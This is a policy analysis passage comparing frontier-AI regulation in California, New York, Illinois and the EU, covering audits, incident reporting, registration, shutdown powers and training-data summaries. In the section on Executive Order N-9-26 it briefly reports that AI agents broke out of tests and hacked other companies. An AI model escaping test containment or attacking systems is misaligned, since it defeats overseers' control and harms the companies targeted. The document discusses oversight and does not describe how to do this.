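The main legal incentive for a developer to hire an auditor is that it could cite the audit in a lawsuit as evidence that it had taken care. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts might treat the audit as a mitigating factor.

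An audit could also hurt the developer. If the report listed a serious deficiency that the developer never corrected, a plaintiff would want the court to see it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a narrow audit or none. The sentence applies to suits over harm, so it may not help a developer that the state sues for publishing a false transparency report.

CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that industry can't be left to "simply grade its own homework". The two laws still allow this, because a developer that expects a bad result can decline to hire an auditor.

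### Executive Order N-9-26

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) in response to attempts to make biological weapons with AI and to incidents in which AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked other companies. He gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to consult national experts and the Office of Emergency Services on four possible changes to the law:

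1. placing independent verification organizations inside large frontier developers' laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations;
2. requiring independent verification of developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
3. requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an independent verification organization would keep testing;
4. expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of cases in which developers lose control of a model.

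CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* points out that much of this had appeared in SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed. Wiener said he was glad that his earlier work was "still being used to guide policy in 2026".

The order also shortened the agency's deadlines. The agency must now publish the criteria for independent verification organizations by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028, and set up the register of auditors by 1 December 2027 instead of 1 January 2029. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029, because the statute sets that date and the governor can't change a statute by order.

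### What the November recommendations would change in the documents

Newsom released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it: Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive, and the scholars Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. In his announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), Newsom summarized the report's central idea as having the state set baseline standards and independent testers check companies against them throughout training, development and deployment.

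According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu Agency, licensed independent verification organizations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and continually assess developers. Developers would have to give them sufficient access to the models. The following changes to what developers must document and who checks it are drawn from that article and CalMatters' account of the recommendations.

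| Subject | Current California law | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Large developers describe their own approach to risk | The state sets standards for safety, security and transparency |
| Independent testing | Voluntary, though large developers must disclose the extent of third-party involvement | Compulsory, by licensed organizations |
| Auditors' findings | The auditor reports to the company | State regulators also receive the unredacted findings |
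| Critical safety incidents | A report within 15 days | A report within 48 hours, covering more kinds of incident |
| AI used to develop AI | Large developers send confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Developers also disclose how much computing power they devote to it |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for certain employees | Protection for contractors and former employees too |

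One of SB 53's main weaknesses is that it does not specify how much detail a summary needs. A state transparency standard could fix this, for example by requiring the actual score on each test of dangerous capabilities and a description of the test. Compulsory testing would then give someone outside the company a chance to check the score.

Regulators need the auditor's unredacted findings, which may contain trade secrets or information useful to an attacker. The public could still learn a lot if the state published the auditor's main conclusions next to the developer's own summary. If those conclusions stay confidential, journalists and researchers will have to trust the regulator as well as the developer.

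The wider definition of an incident would probably matter more than the 48-hour deadline. Under the current definition, the July attack on Hugging Face may not have been reportable. If the 48 hours began at discovery, as the current 15 days do, a report would have arrived too late to stop that attack, although it could have helped officials warn other companies.

### Shutdown orders and limits on AI research

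Another recommendation would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they could shut a model down in an emergency. That may be possible for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but no developer can recall every copy of an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

State officials could also order a shutdown, but only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and seek a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the danger passed.

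The state would also gain the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes the limit as a cap on the computing power that a company may devote to AI systems doing AI research. To enforce the cap, officials would need to know how much computing power companies use this way, which helps explain why the recommendations would make companies disclose it.

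### Auditors who need the laboratories' goodwill

At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, testified that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. The admission is credible because it doesn't help METR's own reputation. The ban on payments that depend on the result doesn't solve this problem, because an auditor who receives the same fee whatever the report says can still lose the next contract over a harsh one.

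The November report recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. A company could then not replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one. It could still hinder the audit by answering slowly or providing a model without the tools that make it dangerous, so the state would also have to enforce the auditors' right of access. Auditors assigned by the state might start to write what officials want to hear. That seems a smaller risk than letting companies choose their auditors, provided officials can remove an auditor only for stated reasons such as incompetence or a conflict of interest.

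### Standards, staff and cost

AI auditors have fewer established standards to work with than accountants, who can compare a company's books with accounting rules. In its letter on SB 813, BSA, a trade group for software companies, warned that the state could favour particular methods and benchmarks too early. It wanted lawmakers to decide where independent verification was necessary before regulating the organizations that might perform it, and complained that the bill did little to ensure auditors' quality. BSA's concern about methods is sound, although its members would bear some of the cost of compulsory audits. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and an outside auditor would face the same difficulty.

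Auditors can check many things without judging how dangerous a model is. They can find out whether the developer ran the tests it described, whether the published results match its records, whether it left out an unfavourable result, and whether it followed its framework. California could require these checks first and add judgements of danger as the methods for making them improve.

Finding qualified people may be harder. The companies employ many of the experts, so auditors will often have to recruit from them, and the 12-month rule will prevent some new recruits from auditing their former employers. California has also not accredited anyone yet. The criteria are not due until May 2027, and the agency must then assess applications, so a testing requirement that took effect early in 2027 would start before any testers were accredited.

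The cost of audits depends on which companies the law would cover, and accounts of the recommendations differ. Newsom's announcement refers to baseline standards for "all AI companies", while UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models. A hypothetical $5 million audit would cost a developer just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold about 1 percent of its annual revenue, but it could ruin a start-up. That audit would also cost five times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation, so a company might save money by breaking the law unless the legislature raised the penalties or let the state stop the model's release.

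The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that companies pay to auditors, to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. This is a poor way to raise money, because the most thorough audits would carry the highest charge. A levy based on revenue or computing power would not have that effect.

### Industry's response and the draft legislation

The largest developers are more welcoming of independent checks than the trade groups are. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they will commit to third-party monitoring, and Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged by the November report's contribution on independent evaluation. Cuéllar also co-wrote the Carnegie study, which lists 13 authors. The trade groups BSA (2025) and TechCA opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. Neither company's commitment settles who would choose the auditor or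 who would see the findings, and a law could demand more on both points than a laboratory would offer voluntarily.

None of the recommendations can take effect without legislation. On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted a bill and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Lawmakers could not propose new bills until they returned on 7 December, which left them about two weeks of the 30 days. The speaker of the Assembly has called AI safety a top priority, Wiblin reports, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses.

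If Newsom's timetable fails, the decision will pass to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January. He has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". It is less clear how much priority he gives mandatory testing, the recommendation that would do the most to verify what developers publish.

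## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. Most of their wording comes from California's SB 53, although New York's legislature had first passed a very different bill. The RAISE Act requires large developers to register with the state. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires audits starting in 2028. California is still debating compulsory audits.

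### How New York came to adopt California's text

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about three months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. That version defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, it also covered developers that spent at least $5 million on "knowledge distillation", or using a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A start-up with billions from investors and no revenue could have counted as large under this test, though it counts as small under SB 53.

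Before deploying a model, a large developer had to publish a "safety and security protocol". According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the protocol had to describe in detail how the developer tested for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The tests had to consider what might happen if someone modified the model, gave it more computing power or used it to create another frontier model. The developer also had to write its commitments specifically enough that others could readily tell whether it had kept them.

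SB 53 has no such rule on specificity. One would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI defended itself partly by calling its own framework ambiguous. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act also gave state officials access to unredacted protocols. According to Mondaq, it required an annual independent audit, and according to Jones Walker, it protected employees who reported dangers.

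Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature pass amendments she had already negotiated (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*). Lawmakers introduced the amendments on 6 January 2026 and finished passing them on 11 March, and Hochul signed them on 27 March (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). The amendments repealed and replaced the original article. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes much of the new text as California's, with several New York provisions kept.

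Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. Hochul gave a different reason in her announcement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*: the law "builds on California's recently adopted framework, creating a unified benchmark". Developers benefit from one set of definitions, but New York could have kept the specificity rule without creating a conflict, because a precise framework would also satisfy SB 53.

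### What New York requires

The amended text, which the New York State Senate publishes as S. 8828, uses California's thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. It defines its geographic scope more clearly than SB 53, covering only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts Empire AI, a public research consortium, and academic research at the state's accredited universities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers.

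Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report has the same seven basic items as California's, and large developers must add the same four summaries about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework on the same ten topics. New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, whereas California requires them to describe only their approach. The phrase "in detail" gives the Attorney General some basis for challenging a paragraph with no substance, but it doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

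New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so it can't wait until it finishes investigating. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as in California. New York also copied California's four kinds of incident word for word, so the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face might not have been reportable there either.

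New York's main addition is a filing duty. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of supervision. The statement covers:

- the company's names and its addresses in the state;
- its owners, including anyone with 5 percent or more of a private company;
- three people whom officials can contact.

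The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details materially change or the model changes owners.

The statement that a developer must file before release does not cover the model's tests or risks. But the state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so the public can see which ones accept that they are large frontier developers. This will be useful because outsiders can seldom verify how much computing power a developer used in training.

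The Department of Financial Services runs the system through a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Jones Walker notes the department's reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement. Large developers must send DIGIT summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that, under current guidance, these are due within 30 days after each quarter ends. A developer can propose another schedule, but DIGIT must agree to it, whereas under California's law developers only have to notify the state.

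DIGIT can also make rules, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. DIGIT may consider requiring more reports or publications, including frameworks sent directly to the office. New York could therefore fix some of the vagueness it copied from California without passing another law, for instance by requiring actual test scores. A developer might challenge an ambitious rule as going beyond the act.

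The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, on the same grounds as in SB 53. DIGIT can separately fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or correct a false one. A full year without filing would cost $365,000, a trivial amount for any company above the revenue threshold. As in California, the act provides no penalty when a smaller frontier developer publishes nothing.

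DIGIT launched its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register. A state spokesperson declined to explain how officials would act against companies that don't.

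The supervisors are still hiring staff. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, only in September. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce AI laws, for which she was still recruiting. New York has also opened a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly.

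### What Illinois's auditors will examine

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the law is formally called, has the same computing and revenue thresholds as the other two laws. It requires the same transparency report and framework, and it adopts New York's 72-hour deadline, disclosure statement and maximum penalties. Companies must send the statement to the state's emergency management agency and renew it every year.

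SB 315 requires large developers to have a framework and begin annual audits from 1 January 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives the same date for transparency reports, but the bill's text doesn't postpone them, so they appear to be due from January 2027. Large developers would then have to summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require, though most can use their California framework for that year.

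A large developer will have to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier-model safety. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The act doesn't prohibit auditors from examining a company they recently worked for, but the report must disclose any conflicts of interest.

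The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the act's section on published documents, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries on internal use and the ban on false statements. An auditor could therefore compare a system card with the developer's records and find, for example, that the developer had left out an unfavourable test.

The auditor doesn't have to rerun any tests or decide whether a model is safe. A company with an undemanding framework can pass the audit by doing little. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the company reported every incident, because the duty to report is in another section. However, the framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

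The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Such precautions make sense for information that could help someone build a weapon, but they could also make a complicated audit slow and hard to check afterwards.

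The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail and describe the auditor's methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. California's AB 1405 doesn't guarantee that the public can read any of the findings of a voluntary audit.

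Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act lets the company redact that version too. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected the state to obtain some. The Attorney General might need a subpoena or a lawsuit to get one. Under California's November recommendations, regulators would receive the unredacted findings, which would avoid this problem.

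### The three laws compared

The table sets the two newer laws beside SB 53. "Copied" means that the provision is substantially the same.

| Provision | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | More than 10^26 operations; large developers have over $500 million in revenue | Copied | Copied |
| Transparency report | Seven basic items, plus four summaries from large developers | Copied | Copied; **added**: summaries in machine-readable form |
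| Framework | Approach to ten topics | Copied; **added**: "in detail" | Copied, but only from 2028 |
| Access that doesn't count as deployment | Mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Copied | **Weakened**: also mainly for researching the model |
| Kinds of critical safety incident | Four | Copied | Copied |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | **Strengthened**: 72 hours | **Strengthened**: 72 hours |
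| Registration | None | **Added**: renewed every two years | **Added**: renewed every year |
| Independent audit | Voluntary | Voluntary | **Added**: annual from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | For certain employees | **Weakened**: none in the act | Copied |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | **Strengthened**: $3 million after the first | **Strengthened**: $3 million after the first |

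Companies often call an early release a "research preview", and they might argue that Illinois's wider exception for research keeps such a release from counting as a deployment there. The argument should fail if customers mainly use the model for their own work, because the exception covers research on the model itself. The argument also won't help a developer that offers the same preview in California or New York.

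The RAISE Act's lack of whistleblower protection is more serious. New York's Attorney General urged AI workers in September to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). Other laws may protect workers who do so, but the RAISE Act adds no protection of its own.

### Whether one system card could satisfy all three states

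One system card could supply the contents of all three transparency reports. The laws require the same information, accept a system card or model card, and set the deadline at deployment. A developer that already publishes a full card for California would need to change very little.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to provide their four summaries in machine-readable form, "to facilitate verification of model claims", but doesn't define "machine-readable". The clause that allows developers to use system cards mentions the paragraphs on contents but not the paragraph on format, so a PDF alone may not be enough. A cautious developer would also publish a structured data file. Software could then collect the results for many models, but this would be of little use if the summaries contained no figures.

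Suppose a developer with $600 million in annual revenue releases a frontier model in all three states in March 2027. It can publish the same system card and data file in each state and reuse its California framework. It must also register in New York and Illinois, pay both states' fees, and send all three states its summaries on internal use. It should plan to report any critical safety incident within 72 hours, and in 2028 it will need an auditor. A system card can't meet any of these other duties. California's AB 2013 also requires a summary of training data, which none of the three transparency reports covers.

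Using one card also means that one mistake could break three laws. If the card contained a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, the maximum penalties for a first violation would be:

$1 million + $1 million + $1 million = $3 million

For a later violation they would be:

$1 million + $3 million + $3 million = $7 million

The larger sum is still modest, at about 1.2 percent of this developer's annual revenue. The number of enforcers may matter more, because a developer that expects California's Attorney General to overlook a weak report must now consider two others, each of whom can sue independently.

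### How far California set a precedent

The shared wording is strong evidence that SB 53 set a precedent. New York and Illinois copied its general idea and also details that a drafter starting afresh would be unlikely to reproduce, such as the exclusion of falls in share prices from property damage. Hochul credited California's framework, and Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as modelled on the laws of California and New York. The lopsided votes in Illinois suggest that this approach can also attract support from both parties.

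New York's legislature had approved its own bill before SB 53 became law, so the original idea did not come from California, although the text that later replaced the bill did. Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the RAISE Act's sponsors, said that it "moves beyond California's SB53 in significant ways". The final law does go further on registration and reporting deadlines, but it lost several of the stricter provisions that the legislature had passed.

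Illinois then borrowed from both California's and New York's laws. It also enacted an audit requirement that California had dropped from SB 53 and that New York, if Mondaq's summary is correct, had dropped from the RAISE Act. Each state can apparently treat the others' laws as a minimum and restore requirements that earlier compromises removed.

Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly drew on the 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act, using its terms "critical harm" and "safety and security protocol". It would have let a developer comply partly by accepting safety requirements adopted under the European Union's AI Act, or by making an agreement with a federal agency. SB 315 has no European option, but it lets developers rely on a federal rule that the state considers equivalent.

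There is little evidence that other states have adopted similar laws. Legal 500 names Connecticut and Colorado among the states with recent AI laws, but its list also covers laws on chatbots, advertising and pricing, and it doesn't attribute a frontier-model law to either state. In late November 2026, Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) still named only California, New York and Illinois when it described a national standard for frontier developers.

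Laws in three states may be enough to set a national standard for published documents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers offer the same models across the country. That is right about system cards, since a company has no reason to write a worse one for other states. Mondaq describes the RAISE Act as "another unique state standard", which fairly describes the registration, reporting and audit duties.

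Those duties may soon diverge further. DIGIT can add its own reporting requirements, and Hochul said in September that she would look for ways to build on the RAISE Act. California's governor wants incident reports within 48 hours, which would make New York's deadline the longer of the two.

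## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers far more models than the American state laws and requires more information about each one, but most of it goes to regulators and business customers. A company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the Union must keep a technical file, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the Union's executive, could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information later that month.

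### Which models and companies the Act covers

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Companies needed something easier to measure, so the Commission included a training compute threshold in its July 2025 guidelines. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the guidelines cover models that took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language. They also cover models that turn text into images or video. The threshold is a thousandth of California's, and even AI21 Labs, whose model took 6 × 10^23 operations to train, was well over it.

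The number is only an indication, and the guidelines are not legally binding. A larger model can still be too specialised to count, for example if it only transcribes speech.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. The hypothetical model that SB 53 would not cover, at 7.2 × 10^25 operations, is about seven times over this threshold. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training ends. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite reaching the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and its guidance treats a model's autonomy and use of tools as potentially decisive.

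The provider is the company that develops a model, or commissions it, and places it on the Union's market under its own name. Article 54 requires a provider based outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) also notes. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and deals with the authorities. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and inform the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. California's SB 53 does not require foreign developers to appoint a representative in the state.

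Many companies retrain a model that somebody else built. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes a provider itself if its own training used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Suppose the original took 6 × 10^24 operations. The limit is then

(6 × 10^24) ÷ 3 = 2 × 10^24 operations

A firm that uses 10^21 operations to adapt the model to medical records stays far below the threshold for becoming a provider. If it uses 3 × 10^24 operations, it becomes a provider, but it has to document only its changes and the data it added. If the firm can't find out how many operations it took to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10^23, or a third of 10^25 if the original has systemic risk.

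SB 53 leaves this situation unclear, so a definite rule is an improvement. But very few companies will reach a limit as high as a third. The limit also measures the wrong thing for safety, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, for example, so it doesn't need the European documents until August 2027, when it may have already retired the model. A provider may leave details about an old model's training data out of the public summary if recovering them would take disproportionate effort, but it must explain why they are missing.

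### What every provider must document

The European Commission's *Article 53* reproduces the four main duties. The first is to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which providers may adapt "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*. The list opens with a general description, which DATUREX's *Annex XI* sets out:

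- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of system it can go into;
- the policies on acceptable use;
- the release date and methods of distribution;
- the architecture and number of parameters;
- the types and formats of input and output;
- the licence.

The provider must then describe how it designed and trained the model and why it made its main choices. It must also explain where the training data came from and how it selected the data and looked for biases. Finally, it must state the computing power used in training and the energy consumed. Companies seldom publish much of this, as the Stanford index found for training compute.

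A provider doesn't send its documentation to anyone before release. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider gives it to the AI Office on request, and national authorities can ask the AI Office to obtain it for them. Missing documentation can therefore go unnoticed until the AI Office asks for it. Officials must keep trade secrets in the documentation confidential.

The second duty concerns companies that want to build the model into their own products. The provider must give them enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to meet their own obligations under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, and SpringLex's *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)* reproduces the start of that list. The contents overlap with the file for regulators but add practical matters,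 such as how the model works with outside hardware and software. Annex XII does not list test results, computing power or energy. A firm that makes software for hospitals could still argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without seeing how the model performs on medical questions.

Both annexes give little detail, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds some. Independent experts wrote this voluntary guide in consultation with companies and other groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

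The transparency chapter combines the two annexes in a Model Documentation Form. Boxes beside each entry show whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. A company that signs the code agrees to complete the form by the time it releases the model and to keep old versions for ten years after the release. It must also publish an address for requests and normally answer customers within 14 days. The code encourages but does not require companies to publish parts of the form.

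The third duty requires the provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse text and data, unless the owner has reserved that right. The policy must explain how the provider finds and respects these reservations. For instance, a company that signed the code has promised that its crawlers will stay off a newspaper's website if the site carries an instruction excluding them. The provider doesn't have to publish the policy.

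The fourth document, which is public, is a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. One purpose of the summary is to help copyright holders exercise their rights. It lists the main data collections, according to the Commission, as reported in IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission wrote the mandatory template after a consultation that received over 430 responses.

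The template requires more detail than California's AB 2013. A provider that gathered data from the web must name the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies must name the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. An illustrator can therefore check whether a provider took a lot of content from the portfolio site she uses. Her own small website probably won't be listed, and a site's presence on the list doesn't prove that the provider copied her drawings.

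Other parts of the template require much less detail. A provider that licensed data from publishers can say so without naming them. Providers report the size of their data in one of three broad bands, which for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. xAI chose the top band for Grok 4.5, which shows only that the model's text data exceeds 10 trillion tokens.

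### The exemption for open-source models

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the technical file or the information for customers. To qualify, they must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and they must publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. According to the Commission's guidelines, a licence would not qualify if it forbade commercial use or required very large companies to ask for permission. Meta's Llama licences contain a permission requirement of this kind.

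A provider that qualifies for the exemption must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. This makes sense because people who download a model can test it themselves but can't tell from its parameters what it was trained on. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and to document those attempts. The provider must also assess and reduce what Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* calls "possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the computers that hold it against attack. The provider's technical file must include the evaluation results and describe the attempts to make the model misbehave.

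The Act's systemic risks go well beyond the risks SB 53 covers. The Commission lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act's definition of systemic risk, included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. Fatal medical advice given separately to thousands of people could therefore count, though it probably couldn't under SB 53.

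The code's safety chapter turns these duties into two main documents. One is a framework that sets out how the company assesses and manages risk, much like the one SB 53 requires. The other is a Safety and Security Model Report on each model, which describes the model, the risks the company looked for, the tests it ran and the safeguards it chose. The company must justify its decision to go ahead, state how much margin for error it has, and explain what would make the justification fail. For each relevant test, it includes at least five random samples of inputs and the model's outputs.

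Test samples and stated margins of error are much more useful to a regulator than the summaries SB 53 requires. An official can use the samples to judge whether a test was hard enough to reveal anything, and the margins of error make it difficult to base a conclusion on a vague comparison with an earlier model.

The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office accepts that the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. This is close to a filing requirement, although the company doesn't have to wait for approval. The public gets a summary only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the company initially decides whether it is.

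The code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents. A company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits the code's cybersecurity category better than it fits most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. But the reporting duty may not have applied, because one of the models involved was a prototype that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

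The table shows who can read each document under the Act and the code.

| Document | Who prepares it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file (Annex XI) | All providers, except those with qualifying open-source models | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for customers (Annex XII) | The same providers | Companies that build on the model |
| Copyright policy | All providers | No duty to publish |
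| Training summary | All providers | Everyone |
| Model Report | Companies that signed the safety chapter and have a model with systemic risk | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary |
| Serious incident report | Providers of models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

### Who signed the code and what refusal changes

According to Arab 48, the Commission's list of signatories to the code includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

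Refusing to sign the code doesn't release a company from any duty in the Act. xAI, for example, rejected the transparency chapter but still had to publish a training summary for Grok 4.5, because the Act itself requires one. Until the Union adopts formal technical standards, signatories can point to the code to show that they comply. A company that hasn't signed must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission judges whether they are adequate. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* gives the same rule for models with systemic risk.

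Kaplan had a point about parts of the code, such as the five random samples and the 14-day deadline, which the Act doesn't mention. A company that refuses to sign can propose something different, but it may not gain much freedom in practice. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. His firm represents foreign providers in Europe, so he has dealt with the office directly, though he also has an interest in clients taking it seriously. If he is right, the code is becoming the standard even for companies that rejected it.

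Signing a code of practice also benefits a company because the Commission must take into account the company's commitments under the code when setting a fine.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate providers and penalise them. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) summarizes its powers. An investigation would typically go through these steps:

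1. The Commission asks for the technical documentation or any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies.
2. If the answers are insufficient, it evaluates the model itself or appoints experts to do so, and the provider must give them access.
3. It requires the provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk.
4. In serious cases, it restricts the model's availability in the Union, withdraws it from the market or recalls it.

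The Commission can also impose a fine of up to 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

0.03 × €500 million = €15 million

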